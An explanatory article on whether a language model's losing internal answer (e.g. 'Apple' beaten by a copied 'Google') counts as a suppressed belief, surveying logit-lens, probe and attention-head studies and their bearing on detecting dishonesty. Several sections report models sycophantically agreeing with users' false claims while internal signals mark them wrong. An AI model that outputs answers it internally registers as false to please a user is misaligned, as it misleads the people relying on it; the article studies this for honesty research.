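# Whether a losing internal pathway's answer counts as a suppressed belief of a language model

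## What is a losing pathway, and what is the dispute about its answer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by scoring every word or word fragment that could come next. A program then uses the scores to pick one. Different parts of the network can push these scores in different directions. One part may raise the score of an answer the network learned in training while another raises the score of a different answer found in the text it has just received, and only one answer can end up with the highest score. The dispute is about whether the model believes the losing answer but doesn't output it, or whether that answer was only ever a number in a calculation. Much of the interest in this dispute concerns honesty, because saying something false by mistake is different from saying it while knowing it is false.

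### From text to the next token

The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. Researchers have traced a good deal of factual recall to the MLPs. The numbers that all these components produce during a run are the model's activations.

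Neither kind of component replaces the vector it receives. Each one adds something to it. The running total at a given position is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the analysis of language models in these terms. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out the inputs to each component and a rescaling step, the total after layer $\ell$ is

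$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with and the other two terms are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ put in. Because the result is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much each component contributed to it. That is what allows talk of a *pathway*: a set of components that together push the output towards a particular answer. (The components aren't independent, though. Later layers take the running total as their input, so deleting an early contribution can change the later ones too.)

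After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a raw score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, a small and much-studied model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program can then take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. One run from input text to scores is a *forward pass*, and it yields one token. To get a longer reply, the program appends the token to the text and runs the network again.

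### The iPhone prompt

Consider this input:

> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

It comes from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Two pathways affect the next token. The *recall pathway* retrieves a fact learned in training and favours "Apple". The *copying pathway* repeats an answer found in the prompt and favours "Google". Ortu and colleagues used only facts that the model completed correctly when the sentence stood alone, so it can produce the true answer. With the false sentence in front, GPT-2 scored the copied answer higher in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. "Apple" is then the *losing answer*, meaning that one pathway favoured it, but another pathway outcompeted that one and the model output something else.

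Some invented numbers show what losing amounts to. Suppose the contributions to the two logits add up like this:

| Source (all figures invented) | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Copying pathway | 9 | 2 |
| Recall pathway | 1 | 6 |
| Everything else | 5 | 5 |
| Final logit | 15 | 13 |

The relative probability of these two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. Here the difference is 2, and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so "Google" is about 7.4 times as probable as "Apple", or roughly 88% to 12%. (The rest of the vocabulary would take a small share from both.) If we remove the recall pathway's row and hold the others fixed, the logits become 14 for "Google" and 7 for "Apple", and Apple's share drops to about 0.1%. The top token is "Google" either way, so someone who saw only the top token would notice no difference, but the recall pathway, despite losing, has multiplied the probability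 of "Apple" by more than a hundred.

The 12% is the probability that "Apple" is the next token after this particular text, so it isn't necessarily the model's confidence that Apple developed the iPhone. The text opens with the word "Redefine", which a reader could reasonably take as an instruction to play along. A cooperative human who took it that way would also write "Google".

The conflict in this artificial example also occurs in real systems. Many systems fetch documents and paste them into the prompt before the model answers, and a document can contradict what the model learned in training. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied models facing this conflict and found it easier to push them into copying from the prompt than to restore recall of what they had learned.

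### Stored, active, and readable

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. They stay the same across forward passes, while the activations are computed anew each time. The weights store the link between the iPhone and Apple even while the model is processing a soup recipe, when the activations may contain nothing about phones.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. A *dispositional* belief is one a person holds even when not using it, as someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. An *occurrent* belief is active at the moment. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where weights would encode dispositional attitudes and activations occurrent ones.

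In the iPhone prompt, the link between the iPhone and "Apple" is stored in the weights, and the recall pathway has also retrieved "Apple" in this forward pass and added to its logit. This differs from a person knowing a name but being unable to recall it. For "Google", the weights contain a general ability to copy, but the pairing with the iPhone comes from the prompt and is lost when the prompt is removed.

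Researchers can't see any of this in the raw numbers, so they use tools such as *logit inspection*, also known as the logit lens. This method takes the matrix that normally converts the final vector into logits and applies it earlier, either to the running total after a middle layer or to what a single component adds. This ranks the tokens at that point in the computation, and repeating it through the layers shows how "Apple" and "Google" rise or fall. The ranking is approximate because the middle layers may arrange information in a format that the final matrix doesn't fit. Lincroft and colleagues also note that the method shows what information is present at a layer, but not what the model uses.

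A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To build one for truth, the researcher collects activations from many true and false sentences, labels them, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information that correlates with truth. That information might reflect some other difference between the two groups. Barez and colleagues point out that even real information about truth may be left over from earlier processing and not used later in the network. To show that the model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to intervene by removing or swapping that part of the activations and checking whether the output changes. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because it may also travel by another route.

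In this research, "suppressed" usually means that something lowered a token's score relative to its rival's. Ortu and colleagues use the word for any component that adds less to the copied answer's logit than to the true answer's. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses logit inspection to find the point at which the correct answer "gets suppressed" when a model counts characters. In ordinary speech, a person who suppresses a belief has the belief. There is plenty of evidence that models suppress tokens, but it doesn't settle whether they have suppressed beliefs in this ordinary sense.

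### What it takes to believe something

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case, even something mundane. They disagree about what it is to have that attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the three theories that matter for the iPhone prompt.

*Representationalism* is the theory that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. The representation must be ready for use in inference and in working out how to get what one wants, not just present somewhere in the head. Philosophers sometimes describe a representation that plays this role as being in the "belief box".

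*Dispositionalism* is the theory that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react as if it were true. Someone who believes the shop is closed will tend to say so if asked, will not walk there for milk, and will be surprised to see customers coming out. On this theory, internal processes matter only because they produce this pattern.

*Interpretationism* also bases belief on the pattern of behaviour, but it attributes to a system the beliefs that best predict what it does when an observer treats it as rational. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a version of this view and tests how well a single inferred degree of belief predicts a model's answers to many differently worded questions.

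The three theories usually agree. A person who believes that it is raining has some representation of rain, reaches for an umbrella, and is easy to predict on the basis of that belief. The theories also mostly agree about language models in general. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews a range of such theories and concludes that almost all of them allow systems built on language models to have beliefs. But a model that can have beliefs might still not believe the losing pathway's answer. This case is hard because the internal state supports one answer while the output gives another, and the theories give different weight to internal states and outputs.

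The dispute is about belief in a functional sense, where a state counts as a belief because of what causes it and what it does, so it doesn't require deciding whether language models are conscious. Some philosophers would object that there is no belief without feeling. On one view that the encyclopedia reports, to believe something just is to feel conviction about it or to be disposed to, and a reader who holds that view may think the question is already settled.

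Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, credits language models with *quasi-beliefs*. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it, whether or not it really believes it. A reader who objects to "the model believes" can substitute "the model quasi-believes", and the puzzle about Apple remains almost unchanged. The substitution isn't quite neutral, however. Chalmers's definition is the interpretationist's definition of belief without the claim to be a theory of belief, so it avoids the question of consciousness by making behaviour the test. A representationalist who thinks that internal role decides the matter would want a different term.

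### Three readings

On the *belief reading*, the model believes the losing answer whatever it outputs. For example, it believes that Apple developed the iPhone even when it outputs "Google", because the same network completes the sentence with "Apple" when there is no false sentence in front of it, and adding one doesn't change the weights.

On the *candidate reading*, the losing answer was an input to the computation, and the model never believed it. Every token in the vocabulary gets a logit, but it is implausible that GPT-2 believes 50,000 different things about who developed the iPhone. "Apple" was promoted more strongly than "banana", which makes it only a better candidate. The stored link is a difficulty for this reading because it existed before the prompt and remains afterwards.

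On the *in-between reading*, it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that the model believes the losing answer, because some of what normally goes with belief is present and some is missing. This reading also holds that no further fact, inside the network or outside it, would settle the question either way, so it differs from being unsure which of the other two readings is correct.

People who share a theory of belief can still disagree about which reading is correct. Two representationalists could agree that the network contains a representation of Apple as the iPhone's developer but disagree about whether a representation that loses plays a belief-like role. Two dispositionalists could disagree about whether the relevant disposition is the one the model shows when the false sentence is in the prompt or the one it shows when the sentence is absent.

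The choice of reading affects whether a false output also counts as dishonest. An output is *truthful* if it matches the world and *honest* if it matches what the speaker believes. As a statement about the real iPhone, "Google" is untruthful on every reading. On the belief reading, it also contradicts something the model believes, so there is at least a case for calling it dishonest. Whether it is a lie depends on what else lying requires, such as an intention to deceive. On the candidate reading, the model has no contrary belief, and "Google" is either an error or plain compliance with the word "Redefine". On the in-between reading, whether the output is dishonest is as unsettled as whether the model believes the losing pathway's answer.

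People who test AI systems for deception have to take a position, stated or not, on whether a losing pathway's answer is a suppressed belief, because the usual definitions of deception presuppose beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder observe. Suppose an AI medical assistant copies a wrong dose from a document in its prompt, and an engineer with a probe finds the right dose in the activations. If this is a copying fault, the engineer needs to fix how the model handles documents. If the model believed the right dose and output the wrong one, the engineer also has a reason to distrust its other answers, including those that don't involve a document.

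## What does the losing pathway contribute to the model's output?

In the invented figures for the iPhone prompt, the recall pathway lost because it added less to "Apple" than the copying pathway added to "Google". But when Ortu and colleagues studied a real model, GPT-2, they found that the components that most favoured the true answer did little to promote it and worked mainly by lowering the score of the copied answer. Other experiments have found right answers that are the top prediction halfway through the network but not at the end.

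"Losing pathway" covers at least three cases: a pathway that promotes a strong runner-up, one that lowers the winning answer's score without promoting another answer, and one that produces an early answer that later layers overwrite. The difference affects whether there is a suppressed belief, at least on theories on which belief depends on a system's internal workings, because a pathway that lowers the score of "Google" need not represent "Apple".

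### Following the two answers through the network

Ortu and colleagues took their 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual sentences, each with a true ending and a false one. They ran GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and Pythia-6.9B, which is about 60 times as large. The copied answer won in 96% of the prompts in GPT-2 and in about 70% in Pythia.

Logit inspection works at any position in the text, not only the last. In GPT-2's early layers, "Apple" appears at the position of "iPhone", where the first MLP roughly doubles its logit, though it remains small. "Google" appears at its own position in the false sentence. Attention heads later carry both to the last position, where the network makes its prediction. There, both logits rise from below 1 in the first layers to around 15 in the last. "Google" starts to lead clearly only after the fifth layer,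 and its lead then grows.

The late split also occurs in models other than GPT-2. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports a similar test on 31 models, including the much newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. In every family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

The network may keep increasing its support for "Apple" through the layers even as "Google" wins, but the rising logit curve for "Apple" is weak evidence of this. Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the evidence would have to show "Apple" rising relative to words like "banana". Curves for only "Apple" and "Google" can't show that.

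### Votes against the copied answer

Ortu and colleagues next measured what each attention head adds to the two logits at the last position. Several heads contributed strongly to the copied answer. Two others, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) and L11H10, contributed strongly against it, and together they accounted for about 70% of the network's total contribution against the copied answer.

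These heads attend mainly to "Google", the same token the copying heads attend to, and each lowers the "Google" logit by about 1. They contribute less to "Apple" than the average for their layers, although one would expect them to attend to "iPhone" and promote "Apple".

A head assigns each earlier token a weight that sets how much it reads from that token. Multiplying the weight on the copied token by 5 in just these two heads raised GPT-2's rate of true answers from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia raised its rate from 30% to 50%. Removing both heads from GPT-2 cut its rate from 4.13% to 0.65%.

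Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment and reproduced most of it. They also tried a range of multipliers on GPT-2's two heads:

| Multiplier on attention to the copied token | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unmodified) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

(At 100 the model breaks down and mostly outputs neither answer.)

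The heads can bring out a fact without storing it, because lowering the logit of a wrong answer can let the true one win. Facts come out when the heads are turned up and disappear when they are turned off, but that doesn't show that GPT-2 keeps its facts there. Take the earlier invented totals, 15 for "Google" and 13 for "Apple", and suppose "Microsoft" has 12.5. Lowering "Google" by 3 leaves it at 12, and "Apple" wins. But the subtraction helps "Microsoft" against "Google" just as much as it helps "Apple", and if "Apple" had started at 11, "Microsoft" would have won. The true answer comes out only if something else has already given it the second-highest total.

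*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already described what L10H7 does on ordinary web text. Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the network predict a repeat of "love". L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this routine, they kept 76.9% of its effect on the output. The routine doesn't depend on whether the repeated word is true.

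Campregher and colleagues tested whether the two heads push down answers that the model somehow represents as false, or push down copies in general. Turning the heads up when the prompt is true should do harm only if they push down copies in general. The researchers put the true answer in the first sentence, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", and turned the heads up. The heads had earlier favoured "Apple", but now they worked against it. GPT-2's rate of true answers fell below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with 10. Pythia's rate also fell below 70% at 10, and its other outputs were mostly "the" or "also".

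Campregher and colleagues found another problem with the prompts. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as in a sentence about who developed the Apple A5 chip. The model can copy "Apple" from that prompt too, so it doesn't have to recall it from memory. With the multiplier at 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of the prompts with such a hint and 23% of those without one. In 45% of the prompts without a hint it gave neither answer, as one would expect when a subtraction removes the top-ranked answer and the true answer isn't ranked second.

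L10H7 also does little until another component has predicted a copy. McDougall and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 has to supply a name from earlier in the sentence. When they deleted the heads that copy the name, L10H7 and L11H10 suppressed it less strongly, which accounted for 39% of the network's compensation for the deletion. The change in output after deleting a component therefore includes the reactions of other components as well as the loss of its own contribution.

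### A runner-up with support of its own

The 23%, though low, is the best evidence in these experiments that GPT-2 had retrieved anything. The subject in those prompts didn't contain the true answer, and the heads the researchers amplified don't supply it. With about 50,000 tokens to choose from, GPT-2 wouldn't output the true one almost a quarter of the time unless another part of the network had made it more likely. Pythia, which can store more, seems to rely more on recall. Only 29% of its prompts contained a hint, and its results with and without hints were much closer together than GPT-2's.

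Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the part of the model that supplies the memorised answer. They used nearly 63,000 prompts in a question-and-answer format that give a country a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the real one. In Pythia-1.4B, they found one attention head, L15H7, that consistently promoted the memorised capital. Without intervention, the model answered with the memorised capital 43% of the time and the false one from the prompt 26% of the time. When they multiplied part of the head's output by −0.7, the memorised capital fell to 4% and the false one rose to 86%. These changes overstate the head's contribution, because a negative multiplier reverses its effect instead of just removing it. Amplifying the head raised the memorised capital's share by only about 6 percentage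 points.

This head could be a real supplier of content or another suppressor. Yu and colleagues selected it by the difference it makes between the two logits, and a head can score well on that measure by raising "Warsaw" or by lowering "London". The head's weights suggest that it supplies content, because they heavily feature place names and other geographical words. Its effect also failed to carry over to CounterFact's wider range of topics. The effect of a general truth detector or a general copy suppressor should have carried over, whereas a head that handles geography would behave roughly as this one did.

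Yu and colleagues also studied which facts are harder to overwrite. They counted how often each country appears in Pythia's training data and found that the model more often kept the memorised capital for frequently mentioned countries. It also copied a false city less often when that city was well known. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested, gave the memorised answer more often. This suggests that a fact the model has seen often competes more strongly even when it loses, and sometimes wins.

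Later tests have only partly confirmed this picture. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed the effect of size across their 31 models, though it varied a lot between families. The effect of frequency was clear in 17 of them and absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that the study's measure of frequency may fit Qwen3's training data badly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single contradicting passage in the prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not they were certain of the stored fact.

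How often an answer wins is a poor guide to how strongly the model has stored it. With the "Q: ... A:" wording, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0% of Fouilhé and colleagues' prompts. When they kept the false statement but ended the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the same model with the same weights gave the memorised capital in 95%. Repeating the false statement once made every Pythia model give the copied city in at least 85% of prompts. A true answer that never appears may also be one the model hasn't stored. The smaller Pythia models failed to name books' authors even with no false statement in the prompt, so they had no stored answer to compete with a copied one.

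In this research, a "recall pathway" is a set of components that favour the remembered answer on a given kind of prompt. The set isn't fixed, because some of its components may favour the competing answer on another kind of prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that a single component can carry both remembered and contextual information. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favours the copied answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when it's a language.

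If the true answer is the runner-up, weakening the winning answer should make the model give the true one. Farahani and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. They took the average activations for prompts in which the false answer appears in an irrelevant sentence, subtracted the average for prompts that assert it about the subject, and added multiples of the resulting vector while the model ran. They needed a multiple of 30 to restore recall of the true answer and a multiple of −3 to induce copying of the false one. At a multiple of 30, Gemma2-2B went from almost never giving the true answer to giving it in 66% of questions from one benchmark. But this worked only when they added the vector at the false answer's position in the text. Adding it at the last position reduced copying without restoring the true answer.

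This last result doesn't fit well with the idea that "Warsaw" stays just behind "London" until the end. By the last position, there may be no strong second candidate, though a push that large can also simply damage the output. The tenfold difference is harder to interpret because Farahani and colleagues tested recall against confident false statements and copying against vague mentions, so the two pushes had different obstacles to overcome. They had also instructed the models to copy from the context whenever possible.

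### Right answers that disappear on the way

A different kind of losing answer appears when the prompt contains examples with wrong labels. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models lists such as "tomato: sport" and "garlic: sport", then asked for a label for "beet". They also used wrong labels in more realistic tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They used logit inspection to read off an answer after each layer and compared it with the answer the model gave when the examples had correct labels.

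Up to a certain "critical layer", accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt had right or wrong labels. After that layer, accuracy rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones. With wrong labels, the full network of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 37% averaged over 14 tasks, while stopping after layer 16 gave 48%. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the drop in accuracy to attention heads in late layers that find earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong labels.

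They conjectured that the model "knows" the right answer but imitates the wrong one. A middle layer's score of 48% supports "knows" only modestly, since the full model scores 66% with correct labels. The newer *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a much clearer case. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the right answer was readable almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, whether or not the labels were misleading. By layer 14, this had fallen to 0% with misleading labels, but it had also fallen to 49% in the control condition, so misleading labels can't have caused all of the loss.

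Logit inspection is easy to overinterpret. According to *PatchLens*, early layers often yield superficial or apparently unrelated continuations, and information the model relies on later may never reach the top of the ranking. Whether an answer ranks first at some middle layer is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the rest of the network to use it.

A model that appears to overwrite the right answer may never have retrieved it. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice science questions they could answer and added a user's mistaken opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In Llama-3.1-8B, logit inspection at the last position showed all four options near chance until layer 16, and then the user's option rose. To find out when the opinion took effect, they replaced the activations at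 that position, one layer at a time, with those from a run without the opinion. This began to restore the right answer at about layer 12, several layers before any option emerged.

The user's opinion was in place before the search, and it led the heads that fetch the right answer in a plain run to fetch the user's answer instead. At the last position, there was no earlier right answer to overwrite. The method tracked only the letters A to D, so the network might still have represented "helium" as correct somewhere else. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the right answer the model had just given.

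This casts some doubt on other reports of overriding. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a wrong hint from a physician as overriding the model's correct answer, and places the override at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues see answers first emerge at that same layer in the same model. The prompts were different, but the model may have had little of an answer to override by then.

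Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for a signal that survives the user's pressure. In twelve models, a small set of heads responds differently to true and false statements, both when the model evaluates a claim on its own and when a user pushes the claim. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed. However, a signal that "Sydney" is wrong as the capital of Australia does not itself supply the answer "Canberra". The signal works against the winning answer, as copy suppression does, but unlike copy suppression it depends on whether the claim is true. Pandey also inspected three models layer by layer and found a large mid-layer excess in Gemma-2-2B and none in Llama-3.1-70B, which hints that the pattern of a right answer being overridden in later layers may weaken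 in larger models.

### Which of these looks like something the model holds?

The runner-up, "Warsaw", has the best claim to being a suppressed belief. Its support is specific to Poland and comes from a link in the weights, and it is the top answer when the false sentence is absent. Coming second isn't enough by itself, since some token always does, and in many of the altered runs that token was evidently "the".

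An overwritten answer also has content, but perhaps only for a few layers. Probes are needed to tell whether it then disappears or can still be decoded alongside the winning answer. If it disappears, the network keeps only the ability to compute it again. The same is true when a user's opinion redirects the search and the model never retrieves the answer. The model could have produced that answer, but it may not have been present in that forward pass to be suppressed.

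Copy suppression has no content that the model could believe. If an engineer added up every component in GPT-2 that favours "Apple" over "Google" on the iPhone prompt, most of the large total would come from L10H7 and L11H10. These two heads would have pushed "Apple" down if the prompt had said "Apple", so the total doesn't measure the strength of a hidden conviction.

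## Is the losing answer hidden inside the model, or already visible in its output scores?

Logit inspection finds an answer only in the form the model would output. Probes can pick up information in other forms, and for several years researchers have used them to argue that language models know more than they say. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on four models to recognise three properties of a user's request, such as whether it requires outside information or a change to a booking. The probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, and the models did much worse when they had to classify the requests in words. But the probes had learned the classification scheme from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given four examples, so part of the gap may reflect the probes' extra training.

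A gap like this can lie between the activations and the model's output scores, or only between the scores and the word the model produces. In the invented figures for the iPhone prompt, anyone who could read the scores would see "Apple" just behind "Google", so an answer that loses this way isn't hidden in any strong sense.

### Facts a model can recognise but almost never produces

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim a precise form. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by ranking. Take a question, collect plausible answers, score each one, and form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Then

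$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

*External* knowledge is $K$ computed with scores based on the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three such scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. *Internal* knowledge is $K$ computed with scores from a probe on the model's activations as it processes the question and a candidate answer. A model has *hidden* knowledge if the internal score ranks answers clearly better than every external one.

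One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The list has two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranks the correct one higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" in five, and the probe in all eight.

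The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with up to 1,000 different sampled answers to each. Internal knowledge exceeded the best external measure by 40% on average, with gaps of 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. These are relative gaps, so a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

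For 9% of the questions, the models never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it to the list.

That is good evidence of a stored link, but weaker evidence of a losing answer. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" in a forward pass where "Volvo Buses" was already in the text. Similarly, people who can't recall a name may still recognise it on a list. The score doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" was present in the activations when the model produced "BMW", so it may never have been a competing answer.

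Later work suggests that failed retrieval is common. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models could supply 95–98% of a set of facts when the prompt contained the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. Without a reasoning step, the same models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts across differently worded questions. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think." Accuracy on one benchmark still rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning. If a model needs this extra computation to reach an answer, it had probably not reached the answer before.

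### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied a simpler task in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* and reached a more deflationary conclusion. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others contained one change of meaning, usually a switch between positive and negative. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

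The model's *logit margin* on a trial is its logit for YES minus its logit for NO. If the program has to choose between the two words, it picks YES whenever the margin is above zero. Here are six invented margins:

| Conclusion | Margins (invented) |
|---|---|
| Valid | 5.1, 4.2, 3.0 |
| Invalid | 3.5, 2.4, 1.9 |

All six margins are positive, so the answer is YES every time and accuracy is 50%. But the valid conclusions tend to have higher margins. In eight of the nine pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one has the higher margin (the exception is 3.0 against 3.5). That fraction, about 0.89, is the *AUC*, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding the same amount to every margin leaves the AUC unchanged, so it measures how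 well the scores separate the cases regardless of the cut-off between YES and NO. In the invented example, moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.7 would make five of the six answers right.

The measured margin had an AUC of 0.887. A probe on layer 18, tested on logical structures absent from its training, did better at 0.964, but most of what it detected was already in the model's output scores. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even for the invalid conclusions.

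Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single new cut-off on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the one left out. Repeating this for every structure gave 81% accuracy. Subtracting the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, did equally well, as did putting four worked examples in the prompt. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and largely preserved the ranking of the trials by margin, so they seem to have helped mainly by shifting the cut-off rather than by teaching the model logic.

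The probe's score should also be discounted somewhat. A probe trained with the premises removed from the prompt still reached 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions are implausible on their own. The premises mattered most when the alteration kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things in a sentence. In those cases, the ordinary probe scored 0.915 and the one trained without premises scored 0.592.

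### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison between probe and margin to separate three explanations for a model whose answers are no better than chance:

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Would a new cut-off repair the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Yes |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | No |
| Absent | Low | Low | No |

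Qwen3-0.6B's logic verdicts are mostly miscalibrated, and it is hard to find a hidden belief in them. On a trial with an invalid conclusion, the margin still favours YES, but by less than usual. Someone can read "invalid" from that margin only by comparing it with the margins on other trials and choosing a cutoff for NO. Similarly, a friend might call every film good but sound less keen on the bad ones. People who know him might reasonably say that he thinks some of the films are bad, but they would also be relying on other evidence, such as which films he walks out of. A lower margin alone doesn't provide that evidence.

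In a maze task, the model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no answer to suppress. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the model seems to have worked out part of the answer. When both scores are low, the model probably has no active belief about the answer in that forward pass, though a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated format. The model might still be able to work out the answer step by step in writing.

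The idea of a hidden belief is best supported in the concealed case, because there the activations separate right answers from wrong ones and the output scores don't. In the logic task, this part of the gap was small and shrank as model size increased. The probe beat the output-score margin by 0.076 in the 0.6B model and by 0.008 in the 8B model. But on the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, a probe recovered the right verdict 63% of the time.

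One result fits none of the three. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin's AUC fell as low as 0.03, meaning the ranking was almost perfectly backwards. The verdict was visible in the output scores, but the answers were wrong, apparently because the model swapped the labels.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the logits. That is right for their logic task, but it doesn't dispose of the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. $K$ is essentially an AUC computed separately for each question, so a cut-off in the wrong place can't lower it. In the Volvo example, adding a constant to all six scores would leave three of eight pairs in the right order. A gap in $K$ therefore looks more like concealment than miscalibration, at least relative to the three external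 scores that Gekhman and colleagues tried. (The two studies also differ in their tasks, since judging a conclusion is easier to read off two logits than recalling a record label.)

The diagnosis applies more strongly to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of medical hazards. The paper reports that a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%, 53 percentage points above the model's behaviour. The model detected 65 hazards and missed 79, a hit rate of 45%, and the 53 points appear to be the difference between that rate and the AUC. If so, the paper compares the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off for calling a case hazardous, with a hit rate that does, and a badly placed cut-off could produce the whole gap.

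### A candidate for real concealment

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) may provide a clearer example. It uses questions whose prompts contradict common sense, such as one describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe recovered the answer that fits the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' Yes/No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Inspecting the logits at the probe's layer gave results close to chance, and rescaling the Yes/No scores barely helped, which counts against simple miscalibration. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 99% when it could choose between two causal directions labelled A and B, so the answer was available for output in that format but not through an ordinary Yes or No.

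There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the test's labels partly track the format of the question, so the probe may have learned the format instead. On stricter items built to separate causation from association, Qwen2.5-14B's probe and its stated answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them.

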